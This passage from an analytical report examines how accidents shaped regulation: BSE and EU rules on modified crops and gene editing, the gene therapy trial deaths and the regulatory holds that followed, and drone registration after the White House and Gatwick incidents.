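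| Austria | 60% | 69% |
| Germany | 57% | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 39% |
| United States | 21% | 14% |

Europeans were already far more worried than Americans about genetic engineering the year before the announcement. Among the four European countries here, Britain had nearly all the sick cattle but the least worry, and its figure did not change between the two surveys. The surveys asked slightly different questions, so small changes mean little, but a large effect of BSE should have shown up in Britain if anywhere.

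In another set of polls, however, the share of British people who strongly opposed modified food rose from 29 percent in 1996 to 40 percent in 1998. Perhaps people who were already worried became angrier. That would matter politically, since people with strong views are more likely to write to supermarkets.

All these polls measured worry about the food, but the argument about BSE is about trust in the people who vouched for it. The nearest thing to evidence on trust comes from an advertising campaign that Monsanto, the American company behind the modified soya, ran in Britain and France in 1998 to reassure consumers. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of modified organisms rose from 44 percent before the campaign to 51 percent afterwards. People may have grown tired of reassurance, but other events that year could also explain the rise.

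One of them was the Pusztai affair. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on television that rats fed on modified potatoes had suffered stunted growth and weakened immune systems. The institute suspended him within days. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged the experiment too flawed to support any conclusion. British newspapers covered the dispute heavily in early 1999, and it probably hardened opinion there. But the affair came almost two years after European retailers had first tried to refuse the soya, so it cannot have started the resistance.

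Two other stories broke just before the ministers met in June 1999. In May, *Nature* published a laboratory study in which pollen from insect-resistant maize killed monarch butterfly caterpillars. At the end of that month, Belgians learned that dioxin, a toxic chemical, had got into chickens and eggs through contaminated animal feed, and two Belgian ministers resigned. The dioxin scandal was another case of officials being slow to warn people about food, so if BSE contributed to the halt in approvals, the scandal probably did too.

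Party politics also played a part. The French Greens entered government for the first time in 1997, and their environment minister, Dominique Voynet, refused to sign consents for two genetically modified products that had already won approval. Her refusal had at least as much to do with the election as with mad cow disease.

Protecting farmers from American competition seems a weaker explanation for Europe's rules, although trade did suffer. The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 1999. But Europe grew very little soya and was nearly self-sufficient in maize, so its farmers gained little from keeping American crops out. Those who kept livestock faced higher feed prices. European companies such as Novartis and Zeneca had also developed many of the modified crops. Vogel and Lynch point out that culture does not explain much either, because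 Europeans ate plenty of frozen and fast food.

Campaign groups and retailers clearly mattered. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth mobilised opposition, and the head of the British frozen food chain Iceland, a Greenpeace member, removed modified soya from the company's own products. American groups campaigned too, but Americans kept buying the food. European campaigners may have had more success partly because their audience had just watched ministers retract a promise about beef. If so, BSE had some of its effect through the campaigns. Tiberghien and Papic add that modified crops affected so many interests, from patents to national identity, that specialist committees could not keep the issue to themselves. That makes it hard to say how much each cause contributed, and nobody has done so convincingly.

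### Vogel's wider thesis and its critics

The American political scientist David Vogel sees the crop rules as part of a longer change. *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2003) argues that American health and environmental rules were often stricter than Europe's from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. For instance, the United States banned most uses of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin after studies that British officials read as showing no cancer risk. From the mid-1980s the positions reversed. Vogel's explanation includes a run of regulatory failures in Europe, of which BSE was the worst, but also the growing influence of green and consumer politics and the growing powers of the EU. *The politics of precaution* emphasizes public pressure and policymakers' own preferences.

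By Vogel's own account, BSE sped up a change that was already under way. Europe's ban on growth hormones in beef took effect in 1989 and its law on genetically modified organisms followed in 1990, both well before the BSE scandal broke.

Critics doubt that the change was as general as Vogel claims. European law requires measures to be proportionate, which restrains precaution, and Vogel's examples are mostly famous disputes, which may not be typical. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by drawing a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000, which makes their study a better test of a general trend. They found only a slight shift towards greater European strictness between 1970 and 2004. This finding doesn't refute the argument about BSE and may even support it. If Europe did not become much stricter about risk in general, its treatment of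 modified crops needs a more specific explanation, and a food scandal is a natural candidate.

### Unreliable assurance as the shared cause

The best defence of the crop rules is that BSE exposed a flaw in the institutions responsible for food safety. British officials had treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, and had worried more about panic than about being wrong. The European Commission accepted their word and let the beef be sold across the continent. When officials said soon afterwards that modified soya was safe, consumers had a good reason to discount it, even if they didn't believe soya had anything to do with prions.

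This seems right as far as it goes. How far it goes depends on what an assurance is worth. Suppose that 1 in 100 new foods is dangerous, and that regulators catch nine out of ten dangerous ones and approve all the safe ones. The chance that an approved food is dangerous is then

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the regulators turn out to approve everything, the chance goes back up to 1%. With these invented figures, someone who loses all faith in the regulators should be ten times as worried as before, but no more worried than if nobody had ever checked the food. They should feel the same about every other new food those regulators approved.

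An institutional flaw therefore calls for an institutional remedy, such as the European Food Safety Authority, which covers all food and separates the scientists who assess a risk from the politicians who may want to play it down. Traceability also suits this flaw, because it makes a product easier to find if an assurance about it proves wrong. The EU introduced similar tracking for cattle and beef after BSE. Labels suit it fairly well, since they let people avoid a food without relying on an official's word about it.

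The halt in approvals fits less well. Pausing while the EU repaired its system for judging food was reasonable, but the new authority existed from 2002 and approvals did not resume until 2004. The choice of which crops to cover fits worst. Since the mid-20th century, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to produce random mutations in seeds, and have sold the useful results. Officials vouched for those plants too, yet the 2001 directive exempts them. A defender can reply that people had eaten such plants for decades, so their safety did not rest on official assurance alone. That is a fair reason to treat new foods differently from old ones, but not to treat genetic modification differently from other new ways of making food, a distinction the EU had drawn in 1990.

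### From the 2018 ruling to the law of 2026

The EU kept that distinction after the scare had passed. Gene editing, including the CRISPR technique that Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. French farming and environmental groups asked the courts whether the 2001 directive covered plants made this way. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did, because the exemption for mutations applied only to older methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full authorisation, even though plants with many random changes made by the older methods were exempt.

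The court was interpreting the law's text and stated purpose, and BSE had no part in the case. A rule can in this way come to apply to things far removed from the accident associated with it. Breeders using a tool that did not exist in 1996 had to meet requirements that legislators had tightened while Europeans were still angry about BSE.

The EU took eight years to change the position. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted it on 17 June 2026. The law creates two categories. The first is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once a check confirms that they qualify, they are treated like conventional plants. The second is for more heavily altered plants, which stay under the rules for modified organisms, with some adjustments. At Parliament's request, plants engineered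 to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't enter the first category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The soya and maize of 1996 carried these two traits.

The European Commission explains that the new law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and that the old rules cover gene-edited plants until then. Six governments voted against the law in the Council of the EU and three abstained, and court challenges may still change or overturn it. In September Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to strike it down, and a German organic plant-breeding association and others brought a separate case, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports. According to the consumer group SAFE (2026), which supports the suit, Slovakia argues that the 2018 ruling makes all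 such plants genetically modified organisms, so the same rules must apply to them. TASR's *PM Fico* quotes the prime minister, Robert Fico, as complaining that the law in effect told people "everything is fine" without evidence.

Even if the law survives, it covers only plants. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that the EU still has no equivalent route for gene-edited farm animals, so a breeder who edited a cow would have to follow all the older rules.

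## A death in a gene therapy trial and the rules for other trials

A death in one gene therapy trial can be evidence about another, because many trials use the same few kinds of virus. BSE, by contrast, was not evidence about soya. Gene therapy treats a disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. Viruses are good at getting into cells, so researchers disable one, load it with the gene and give it to the patient. A virus used this way is called a viral vector. Patterson (2000) told a US Senate subcommittee that, by February 2000, researchers had registered 372 gene therapy trials with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. A quarter of them used adenoviruses, a family that includes some of the viruses that cause the common cold.

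In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, died four days after receiving an adenovirus vector at the University of Pennsylvania. His was the first death attributed directly to gene therapy. Within nine months, US officials had announced measures covering clinical trials of every kind.

### What killed Jesse Gelsinger

Gelsinger had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot properly clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it. The trial tested the safety of rising doses of the vector, and the researchers didn't expect the 18 participants to benefit. Gelsinger's father remembered him saying that the worst that could happen was that he would die and "maybe help doctors figure out a way to save sick babies", as Steinbrook recounts in *The Gelsinger Case*.

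On 13 September, doctors infused about 38 trillion particles of the vector into the artery that feeds the liver. About 18 hours later, Gelsinger was confused and jaundiced. Inflammation spread through his body, his blood stopped clotting normally and his organs failed. The autopsy and later studies pointed to a massive immune reaction to the vector. An NIH report suggested that the dose had saturated the liver and spread to the rest of the body. The researchers had removed two of the virus's genes so that it could not reproduce, but its protein shell remained, and his immune system probably reacted to that. One other participant had received the same dose relative to body weight without life-threatening effects.

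Inspectors found serious failures in how the researchers had run the trial. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was not working well enough to meet the trial's entry requirement. According to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) findings reported in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, two earlier participants had such severe toxic reactions that the researchers should have paused the trial and told the agency immediately, but they did neither. The researchers did not tell volunteers that monkeys had died after receiving high doses. The FDA got the paperwork on two monkey deaths in late October 1999, nearly a year after the animal study ended.

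James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and sponsored the trial, had also helped found Genovo, a company that held the rights to market his discoveries. Wilson and his immediate family owned 30 percent of Genovo, the university owned 3.2 percent, and the company gave the institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form mentioned these financial interests in one sentence, without amounts.

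Gelsinger would not have received the vector that day if the researchers had paused the trial after the earlier reactions or turned him away that morning. The monkey deaths are weaker evidence of a missed warning, because those animals had received more than 15 times his dose for their weight, and monkeys on a dose like his had only minor liver trouble. Steinbrook found no evidence that the financial interests were connected to the death. Wilson contested many of the FDA's findings, and the university maintained that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

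The trial already had an entry requirement and a rule about when to pause, so Gelsinger's death was a stronger reason to check that researchers follow their rules than to add new ones.

### How far the responses reached

| Response | Trials it covered | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on trials, January 2000 | Those of the Pennsylvania institute | Conduct |
| Safety review, from late 1999 | Those with adenovirus vectors | Biology |
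| Monitoring plans and safety meetings, March 2000 | All gene therapy trials | Mostly conduct |
| Measures on consent, training and financial conflicts, May 2000 | Clinical trials of every kind | Conduct |

Only the safety review was based mainly on the biology. An NIH working group examined data from more than 70 adenovirus trials with over 1,200 participants and recommended that the trials continue with greater caution.

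Raub (2000), a health department official, explained to the Senate that the hold in Pennsylvania covered all the institute's trials because poor oversight of one trial suggested that the same sponsor might be overseeing others badly. The FDA did not try to stop the university's thousands of other medical studies. In May 2000 the university ended the institute's work with patients. Five years later the university paid $517,496 to settle civil charges, and Wilson agreed not to sponsor any FDA-regulated trial until 2010. Neither admitted the government's allegations.

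On 7 March 2000, the US health department announced that the FDA would require the sponsors of all gene therapy trials to submit their monitoring plans (HHS, 2000). A monitor checks that researchers follow the protocol and report harm. This requirement passes the first two questions set out earlier in the report, because it would have covered Gelsinger's trial and a competent monitor could well have noticed an ineligible participant or a missed pause. A national safety board for gene therapy, which some NIH advisers wanted, does worse on them. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000) record the objection that such a board would not have changed the outcome in Pennsylvania.

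HHS also wanted quality-control information about the stocks of cells and viruses used to make these treatments. A month earlier, the FDA had learnt that about 20 children with cancer had received a product made from a virus stock that nobody had properly tested for HIV or hepatitis C. The FDA's tests found neither virus, but the episode showed careless practice outside Pennsylvania.

### The harms that other trials had not reported

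The strongest argument for going beyond one institute was that researchers elsewhere had not reported serious adverse events to the NIH. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked everyone using adenovirus vectors for safety data. It received reports of 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which it had never seen, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, which summarised reporting by the *Washington Post*. California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS* reported that the NIH soon raised the total to 970. NIH rules had required researchers to report every such event immediately.

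A serious adverse event is any death, hospitalisation or similar harm during a trial, whatever caused it, and many participants were already gravely ill. Patterson testified that most of the 970 events came from the underlying disease, other drugs such as chemotherapy, or known effects of the vectors, such as fever. Only 85 were both unexpected and possibly connected with the treatment, and researchers were sure of the connection only in Gelsinger's case.

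The count is therefore strong evidence about whether researchers were obeying the NIH, but weak evidence about whether adenoviruses were killing people. Some researchers said they had thought they no longer had to report once the NIH's advisory committee lost its power to approve trials. Others admitted that public reports of deaths and illnesses could "shake investor confidence".

Raub added that a joint review by the two agencies found that researchers in the other trials had reported the events to the FDA properly and on time. This weakens the case for a shared cause, because in Pennsylvania the FDA had not heard about the earlier reactions. The other researchers had broken a different rule, which required them to report to the NIH. That rule was useful because the FDA generally had to keep such reports confidential, while the NIH could publish them, so volunteers and other scientists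 depended on the NIH to learn about harm elsewhere. One centre had suspended a trial in June 1999 after three of its first six participants, all terminally ill with cancer, had died, but the NIH found out only after Gelsinger's death.

### From gene therapy to all clinical trials

On 23 May 2000 the government announced measures for medical research in general. The White House's *President Clinton Announces Strong New Steps to Protect the Safety of Patients* (2000) lists new guidance that researchers should ask for consent again after an unexpected death or serious harm, including one in a trial of similar techniques. The government also promised ethics training for federally funded researchers and proposed fines of up to $250,000 for researchers and $1 million for institutions that repeatedly broke the rules.

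Raub gave two reasons for going so far: officials had no cause to think gene therapy more dangerous than other experimental treatments, and the review boards that are supposed to protect participants were overworked everywhere. The department's inspectors had documented problems with those boards before Gelsinger died, so this is partly a case of an accident leading officials to adopt a remedy that was already available, as Kingdon's theory would predict. There was also a real shared cause, because the same sort of overstretched board reviewed drug and device trials.

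The measures on financial conflicts are harder to connect to the death, since there is no evidence that money contributed to it. A decent justification for them is that a volunteer cannot easily tell whether a researcher with a financial stake in the product is playing down its risks. An NIH working group said in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) that such concerns went well beyond gene therapy. But the measures that applied most widely were mostly advisory. HHS did not issue guidance on financial conflicts until 2004, and the guidance had no legal force. Steinbrook reports that by 2007 Congress had passed no law to improve the protection of research participants, and there were no new federal regulations.

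In November 1999 the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin asked the NIH committee for a moratorium on new trials with all viral vectors, except as a last resort for people with life-threatening illnesses. He argued that researchers knew too little about what these viruses did in the body. Patient groups objected, as did a man who credited gene therapy with shrinking his lung tumours. A working group of the committee advised against the moratorium because it preferred to judge each trial separately and feared that the exception would tempt researchers to promise dying people too much. No committee member called for a vote. Rifkin was right that viral vectors carried unknown risks, but a French trial soon showed that different viruses do very different things inside a cell.

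### Why the leukaemia cases stopped some trials and not others

Doctors at the Necker Hospital in Paris were treating children with X-SCID, a disease in which one faulty gene leaves a child with almost no immune system. They took blood-forming stem cells from each child, used a retrovirus to add a working copy of the gene and returned the cells. Nine of the eleven children improved dramatically, according to *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy*. But in August 2002 a three-year-old boy developed a disease like leukaemia, and in December the doctors reported a second case. Four of the nine eventually developed leukaemia, and one child died.

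After the first case, the FDA halted three American trials of similar treatments for immune deficiencies. In January 2003, after the second, it halted enrollment in every active trial that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, whatever the disease, which BioWorld (2003) describes as a precaution. This affected about 30 trials, which made up half of those using retroviruses and some 15 percent of all gene therapy trials under way. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France* (2003) reports that, within a day of hearing from Paris, German regulators warned researchers who were using live cells modified with retroviruses.

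A second case made a large difference to the evidence. Suppose that each of the eleven children had a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing leukaemia anyway, which is probably too high. The chance of at least one case would be about

11 × 0.001 = 0.011, or 1.1%,

which is unlikely but possible bad luck. There are 55 ways to choose two children from eleven, so the chance of at least two cases would be about

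55 × 0.001² = 0.000055, or 1 in 18,000.

That made the treatment the obvious suspect, and the biology showed which other treatments might carry the same risk. Doctors used a retrovirus because it inserts its genetic material into the cell's chromosomes, so every descendant of the cell inherits the new gene. But they could not control where the material was inserted. *Development of Safer Gene Delivery Systems* explains that the virus's genetic switches can turn on a cancer-promoting gene nearby. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2* reviewed the five leukaemias that had occurred by then in the French trial and a British one. Four involved an insertion at the same gene, LMO2.

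According to *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*, an adenovirus leaves its genes outside the chromosomes, where dividing cells can lose them. Adenovirus trials therefore did not share the cause of the leukaemias. The French doctors modified bone marrow cells in a laboratory instead of infusing trillions of adenovirus particles into a patient's liver, so their method did not carry the risk that killed Gelsinger.

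The risk also depended on the type of cell. Retroviruses tend to insert themselves near genes that are switched on, and LMO2 is switched on early in the formation of blood. A stem cell also produces new cells for years, which gives a dangerous insertion more time to do harm. It therefore made sense to leave out trials that put retroviruses into other cells.

The FDA's hold applied regardless of disease, which was the doubtful part of its scope at the time. X-SCID itself might have added to the danger, because the corrected cells in these children tend to grow into T cells, the kind that became cancerous. Later trials supported the FDA's choice. Insertions at LMO2 also caused leukaemia in patients with Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, another immune disorder, and two people in a trial for chronic granulomatous disease developed a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. A hold limited to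 X-SCID would not have covered either disease. Rifkin's moratorium would have covered far more trials than the FDA's hold, but its exception for last resorts would probably have allowed trials like the French one for children with no matched bone marrow donor.

### CAR-T treatments and the Sarepta deaths

In January 2024, the FDA again acted on concerns about insertion, calling for a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on CAR-T treatments. Doctors take T cells from a person with blood cancer, use a virus to insert a gene that makes the cells attack the cancer, and return them to the patient. Some patients had later developed cancers of the T cells. The warning covered all six products on the market, although they came from several companies and did not all treat the same cancers. All six used a retrovirus to insert the gene permanently. The FDA had not shown that insertion caused every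 case, but a warning needs less proof than a ban. The products stayed on sale because their benefits outweighed the risk.

The next dispute was about how alike two products have to be. Three people died, apparently of acute liver failure, after treatment with gene therapies from the American company Sarepta. Two were children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who could no longer walk, and the third was an adult in a trial for a different disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, as AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reports. In July 2025 the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys, its approved Duchenne treatment. Sarepta refused at first but agreed the following Monday, saying it needed a good working relationship with the regulator, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends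 US Shipments of Elevidys*.

Sarepta had argued that the treatment in the limb-girdle trial was a distinct product, with a different dose and manufacturing process. The FDA was concerned that both products used the same vector, AAVrh74, a form of adeno-associated virus (despite the name, a different virus from the adenovirus that Gelsinger received). Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request* describes both positions and notes that immune reactions to a vector are thought to be a major reason why gene therapies damage the liver. If so, the FDA had the better argument, because the two products carried different genes in the same vector and people had died after receiving each. Sarepta's argument still had some merit, because dose also matters, as it did in Pennsylvania.

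The company was also in a weak position to object, because the FDA had granted AAVrh74 a "platform technology designation" only the month before. That status is for a technology that more than one drug can use without becoming less safe. A company that benefits from treating its products as alike when they work has little basis for objecting when a regulator does the same after a death. The FDA later revoked the designation.

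Restricting only one company's vector may have been too narrow, since other vectors can also provoke immune reactions. The FDA soon narrowed its response in another way, by distinguishing patients who could still walk from those who could not. Shipments of Elevidys for patients who could walk resumed before the end of July, and in November the FDA limited the drug to them and added a boxed warning about liver failure.

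### Delay to the field and safety gained

It is uncertain how much all this slowed gene therapy. A 2024 review, *Gene therapy*, says that Gelsinger's death and the leukaemias held the field back, but deaths discourage volunteers and investors even if regulators do nothing. The technology was also immature. When Gelsinger died, 89 percent of registered trials were still early tests of safety, and an NIH panel had warned in 1995 of shortcomings in every available vector. Researchers kept applying to run studies. The FDA had received 472 applications by March 2005 and 562 by October 2007, an increase of about 35 a year, though it had not yet approved any gene therapy.

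The harm from the 2003 hold is easier to estimate. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that the FDA eased the hold in April, about three months after imposing it. That is a short delay for a research programme, but it could be a long wait for a baby with an immune deficiency that usually kills in the first year of life.

The most convincing gain in safety came from redesigned vectors. After the leukaemias, researchers removed the sequences that switch on neighbouring genes and added sequences that shield the surrounding chromosome. *Mouse Transplant Models for Evaluating the Oncogenic Risk* describes the use of these vectors in a second generation of trials. The hold did not produce the new vectors, but because its boundary was based on the mechanism, researchers knew what they had to fix.

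There is less evidence that the rules about conduct worked. The University of Pennsylvania increased the staff of its regulatory office from 5 to 23 between 1998 and 2005, but this shows only effort, not results. In direct response to the 652 missing reports, the NIH and the FDA opened a public database of gene therapy trials in 2004, where researchers can also report harm. Steinbrook doubts that anyone can know whether research participants became safer, and the NIH's records from before 2000 are too incomplete for comparison.

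## Drone scares at the White House and Gatwick and the rules for model aircraft

American regulators could limit gene therapy trials according to what a virus does inside a cell. They had no criterion that precise for drones, and both American and British rules depend mainly on weight. As a result, a model aeroplane that a hobbyist builds from a kit and flies at a club field usually comes under the same rules as a four-rotor drone that someone flies out of an apartment window.

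One such flight began in downtown Washington on 26 January 2015. A man was flying a friend's quadcopter around his apartment and outside the window when, at about 3 a.m., it climbed to roughly 100 feet and headed west. He could not get it back. He phoned the friend, who couldn't help, and went to bed expecting the battery to run out somewhere over the National Mall. Miller (2015) reports that the drone, a two-foot-wide model sold in shops, crashed in the White House grounds and caused a brief lockdown. The man woke to the news and reported himself to the Secret Service. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia brought no charges and said a forensic analysis had found that the drone was not under his control when it crashed (*U.S. Attorney's Office Will Not Pursue Charges Against Man Whose Errant Drone*, 2015).

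President Obama told CNN that the country lacked "any kind of regulatory structure at all" for such drones (Luckerson, 2015, *Obama calls for drone regulation after White House crash*). That was an exaggeration, because flying over the White House was already illegal and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was drafting rules to allow wider use of drones. The FAA published those rules in February, but they mostly concerned commercial operators. Hobbyists did not have to register until December.

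### Why the United States made hobbyists register

On 19 October 2015 the transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, announced that all drone owners would have to register. In his speech, which appears in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *UAS Task Force / Registration Announcement* (2015), he mentioned drones that had interfered with firefighting in California or come too close to airports, and one that had crashed into a stadium during the US Open tennis tournament. He also said that pilots were reporting drones twice as often as the year before, but did not mention the White House. *DOT/FAA Announce Study of UAS Registration Requirements with Adoption Likely to Follow*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that Foxx attributed the hurried timetable to these incidents and to the million drones Americans were about to buy for the holidays.

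The rule took effect on 21 December. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) includes the White House crash as the fifth of seven examples. It gives much more space to the number of reports of potentially unsafe flying, which rose from 238 in 2014 to 1,133 by early December 2015, and to expected sales of 1.6 million hobby drones that year. The crash therefore seems to have contributed only a little to the rule directly. It may have contributed indirectly, because monthly reports rose from 26 in January 2015 to 50 in February and 85 in March, and pilots who had seen the news may have started reporting drones they would once have ignored. But reports had also climbed through the spring of 2014, when there was no such crash.

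Reports seem to have risen in 2015 mainly because there were more drones, not because owners had become more reckless. The FAA estimated that hobbyists flew about 200,000 drones in 2014. If half of the 1.6 million sold in 2015 were sold before October, there were about a million by then, five times as many. Reports also rose fivefold, from 20 a month in 2014 to 100 a month in 2015 up to the end of September. The comparison is rough, since many of the new drones flew for only part of that period. Airline pilots still had more drones to worry about, and the FAA had good reason to expect even more in January.

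The rule covered drones and model aircraft flown outdoors that weighed more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. A hobbyist had to give a name, postal address and email address, pay $5 and mark every aircraft with one registration number. Failing to register could bring a civil fine of up to $27,500, or a criminal fine of up to $250,000 and up to three years in prison. An advisory task force pointed out that these existing penalties were meant to deter drug traffickers and tax evaders, and asked the FAA to be more lenient with hobbyists who forgot to register.

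### The model flyers' case and the FAA's reply

The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main American association of model flyers, sent a representative to Foxx's announcement, but many of its members wrote to the FAA to object. They argued that "bad actors" would not register, and that nobody can read a small number on a drone in flight. Foxx had compared registering a drone with registering a vehicle, but a witness can read a licence plate from the pavement, whereas the FAA allowed owners to put a drone's number inside the battery compartment.

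Some objectors also cited the academy's analysis of 764 of the FAA's reports. Only 27 described a near collision, and nearly all of those involved military drones that the government had authorised. Most of the rest were sightings. Others pointed out that aircraft hit birds more than 7,000 times a year. The analysis is a fair criticism of the FAA's figures. The comparison with birds is less convincing, because the FAA can restrict where people fly drones but has no such control over birds.

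The FAA made two arguments in reply. The first was that registration would let police trace a drone's owner. Foxx said that police often found a stray drone but had much more trouble finding its owner. That may have been true in general, but it doesn't fit most of the FAA's own seven examples. In four of them, the authorities knew who the operator was without a register. The man in Washington had turned himself in, police had arrested a teacher over the US Open crash, a student faced charges after flying a drone into a football stadium in Kentucky, and police in Pasadena had identified the 24-year-old who lost control of a drone whose debris cut a baby. In two more, drones over wildfires forced firefighting aircraft to leave, and nobody could have read a number in a battery compartment from that distance. Registration might have helped in the seventh, in which a drone brought down a power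 line in West Hollywood.

The second argument for registration, that it educates owners, is stronger. The FAA expected many new owners who knew nothing about airspace, and they had to read a summary of the rules on the registration website before they could finish registering. Foxx said, "It is hard to follow safety rules if you don't know what they are". Someone who flies near an airport out of ignorance might well stop after learning that it is illegal. Ignorance is also a plausible shared cause, because it could lead the new owner of any drone to make the same mistake.

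Experienced model flyers were much less likely to share it. Academy members already had a safety code that required them to put their names and addresses on their aircraft. They asked the FAA to exempt them or at least to accept their membership numbers. The FAA refused to accept the numbers because it could not be sure they were unique and because using them would complicate the website. Those are weak reasons for making people register twice, although each person only had to fill out a short form and pay $5.

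The White House crash shows a gap in the argument that registration teaches drone users the rules. A drone two feet wide would almost certainly have weighed enough to need registration, but only the owner had to register and read the rules. The man who lost control of the drone had borrowed it, so he could have flown it without seeing them.

The compliance rate is hard to estimate. Schroth (2016) reported more than 180,000 registrations by early January 2016, but there were still no figures for holiday drone sales or for how many owners the FAA had penalised. People who already had drones had until 19 February to register, and one registration could cover a dozen aircraft, so dividing registrations by sales would be a poor measure of compliance. The FAA also did not quantify the accidents that registration would prevent. Its estimate of $327 million in net benefits came from replacing a paper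 system for commercial operators with a website.

### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule in court without a lawyer. In 2012 Congress had told the FAA that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". American law counts any unmanned aircraft flown for fun and within the flyer's sight as a model aircraft, so the term includes most hobbyists' quadcopters. The ban on new rules applied only if, among other conditions, the flyer followed the safety guidelines of a national organisation and gave way to aircraft with people on board.

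The FAA replied that this was not a new rule. A much older law required owners to register every aircraft, and it defined an aircraft as any device made or used for flying. According to the FAA, that law had always covered model aircraft, but the agency had chosen not to enforce it. The law firm Hunton observed that the FAA had called its announcement a "clarification" to get around the ban. The definition was so broad that the FAA had to explain that it would keep using its discretion to exclude very light aircraft, such as paper aeroplanes.

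In May 2017, a federal appeals court sided with Taylor and struck down the registration rule as it applied to model aircraft. Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, wrote for the court that the FAA had created new duties and penalties for people who previously had no obligation to deal with it. The court accepted that registration might well make flying safer "to some degree", but said only Congress could lift the ban.

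Congress restored the rule that December with a clause in the annual defence act. In the meantime the law had come close to what many academy members wanted. Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a later case that Taylor lost, explained that the 2012 ban protected only hobbyists who met its conditions and that the FAA had continued to require others to register. For nearly seven months, only people who followed a national club's guidelines were exempt from registration. That boundary matched the likely cause of careless flying better than weight did, though a police officer would have found it harder to check.

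### What people saw at Gatwick

On the evening of 19 December 2018, reports of drones near the runway closed Gatwick, one of London's main airports. It was shut for 30 hours over three days, which disrupted about 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers. Police arrested a couple from a nearby town but released both without charge (DW, *British police release Gatwick drone suspects*, 2018). Detectives looked into 96 other "people of interest" and ruled them all out. Sussex Police ended the investigation the following September (Ward, *Gatwick drone investigation closed by police with no suspect charged*, 2019).

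The police concluded that at least two drones had been in the air. According to FlightGlobal, they relied on 129 sightings, 109 of them from what they called credible witnesses, such as pilots, police officers and airport staff. However, the chief constable had admitted that some of the sightings could have been of the police's own drones (Creedy, 2018, *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry*). The two damaged drones that searchers found near the airport had nothing to do with the closure. Samira Shackle later asked in *The Guardian* what people had seen, and *What happened during the Gatwick Airport drone incident?* (Guernsey Press, 2021) still called the sightings unexplained.

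A pilot is probably better than most people at telling a drone from a distant aeroplane. But the 109 credible sightings were not independent, because once the airport had closed, everyone there was looking for a drone and the police were flying drones of their own. The first few reports are therefore much stronger evidence than the later ones. There may well have been a drone at the start, but the number of sightings is little evidence of one.

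### British rules before and after Gatwick

Chris Grayling, the transport secretary, announced new measures on 7 January 2019, less than three weeks after the closure, but the government had been working on drone rules since before Gatwick closed. It had consulted the public between July and September 2018, according to the Department for Transport (2019), and had already passed a law on registration.

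| Measure | Position when Gatwick closed | Position in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 400-foot height limit | In force since July 2018 | In force |
| Ban on flying near airports | Within 1 km, since July 2018 | Within 5 km |
| Register of operators and test for pilots | Law passed | Due to start in November 2019 |
| On-the-spot fines and power to demand evidence | In preparation | In a draft bill |
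| Stop and search near airports | Not announced | In a draft bill |

In an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Drones* (2019), an opposition MP suggested that officials had worked through the holidays to make Grayling look in charge. Grayling replied that they had finished the response before Christmas, after months of work. If so, they had time for only a few changes after the closure began on 19 December. This looks like another case of an accident speeding up existing proposals. The stop-and-search power is the most likely substantive addition. Grayling did not mention it in January, and when ministers announced it soon afterwards, in *New drone safety partnership with business launched as government sets out plans*, they said it would help police deal with disruption like that at Gatwick.

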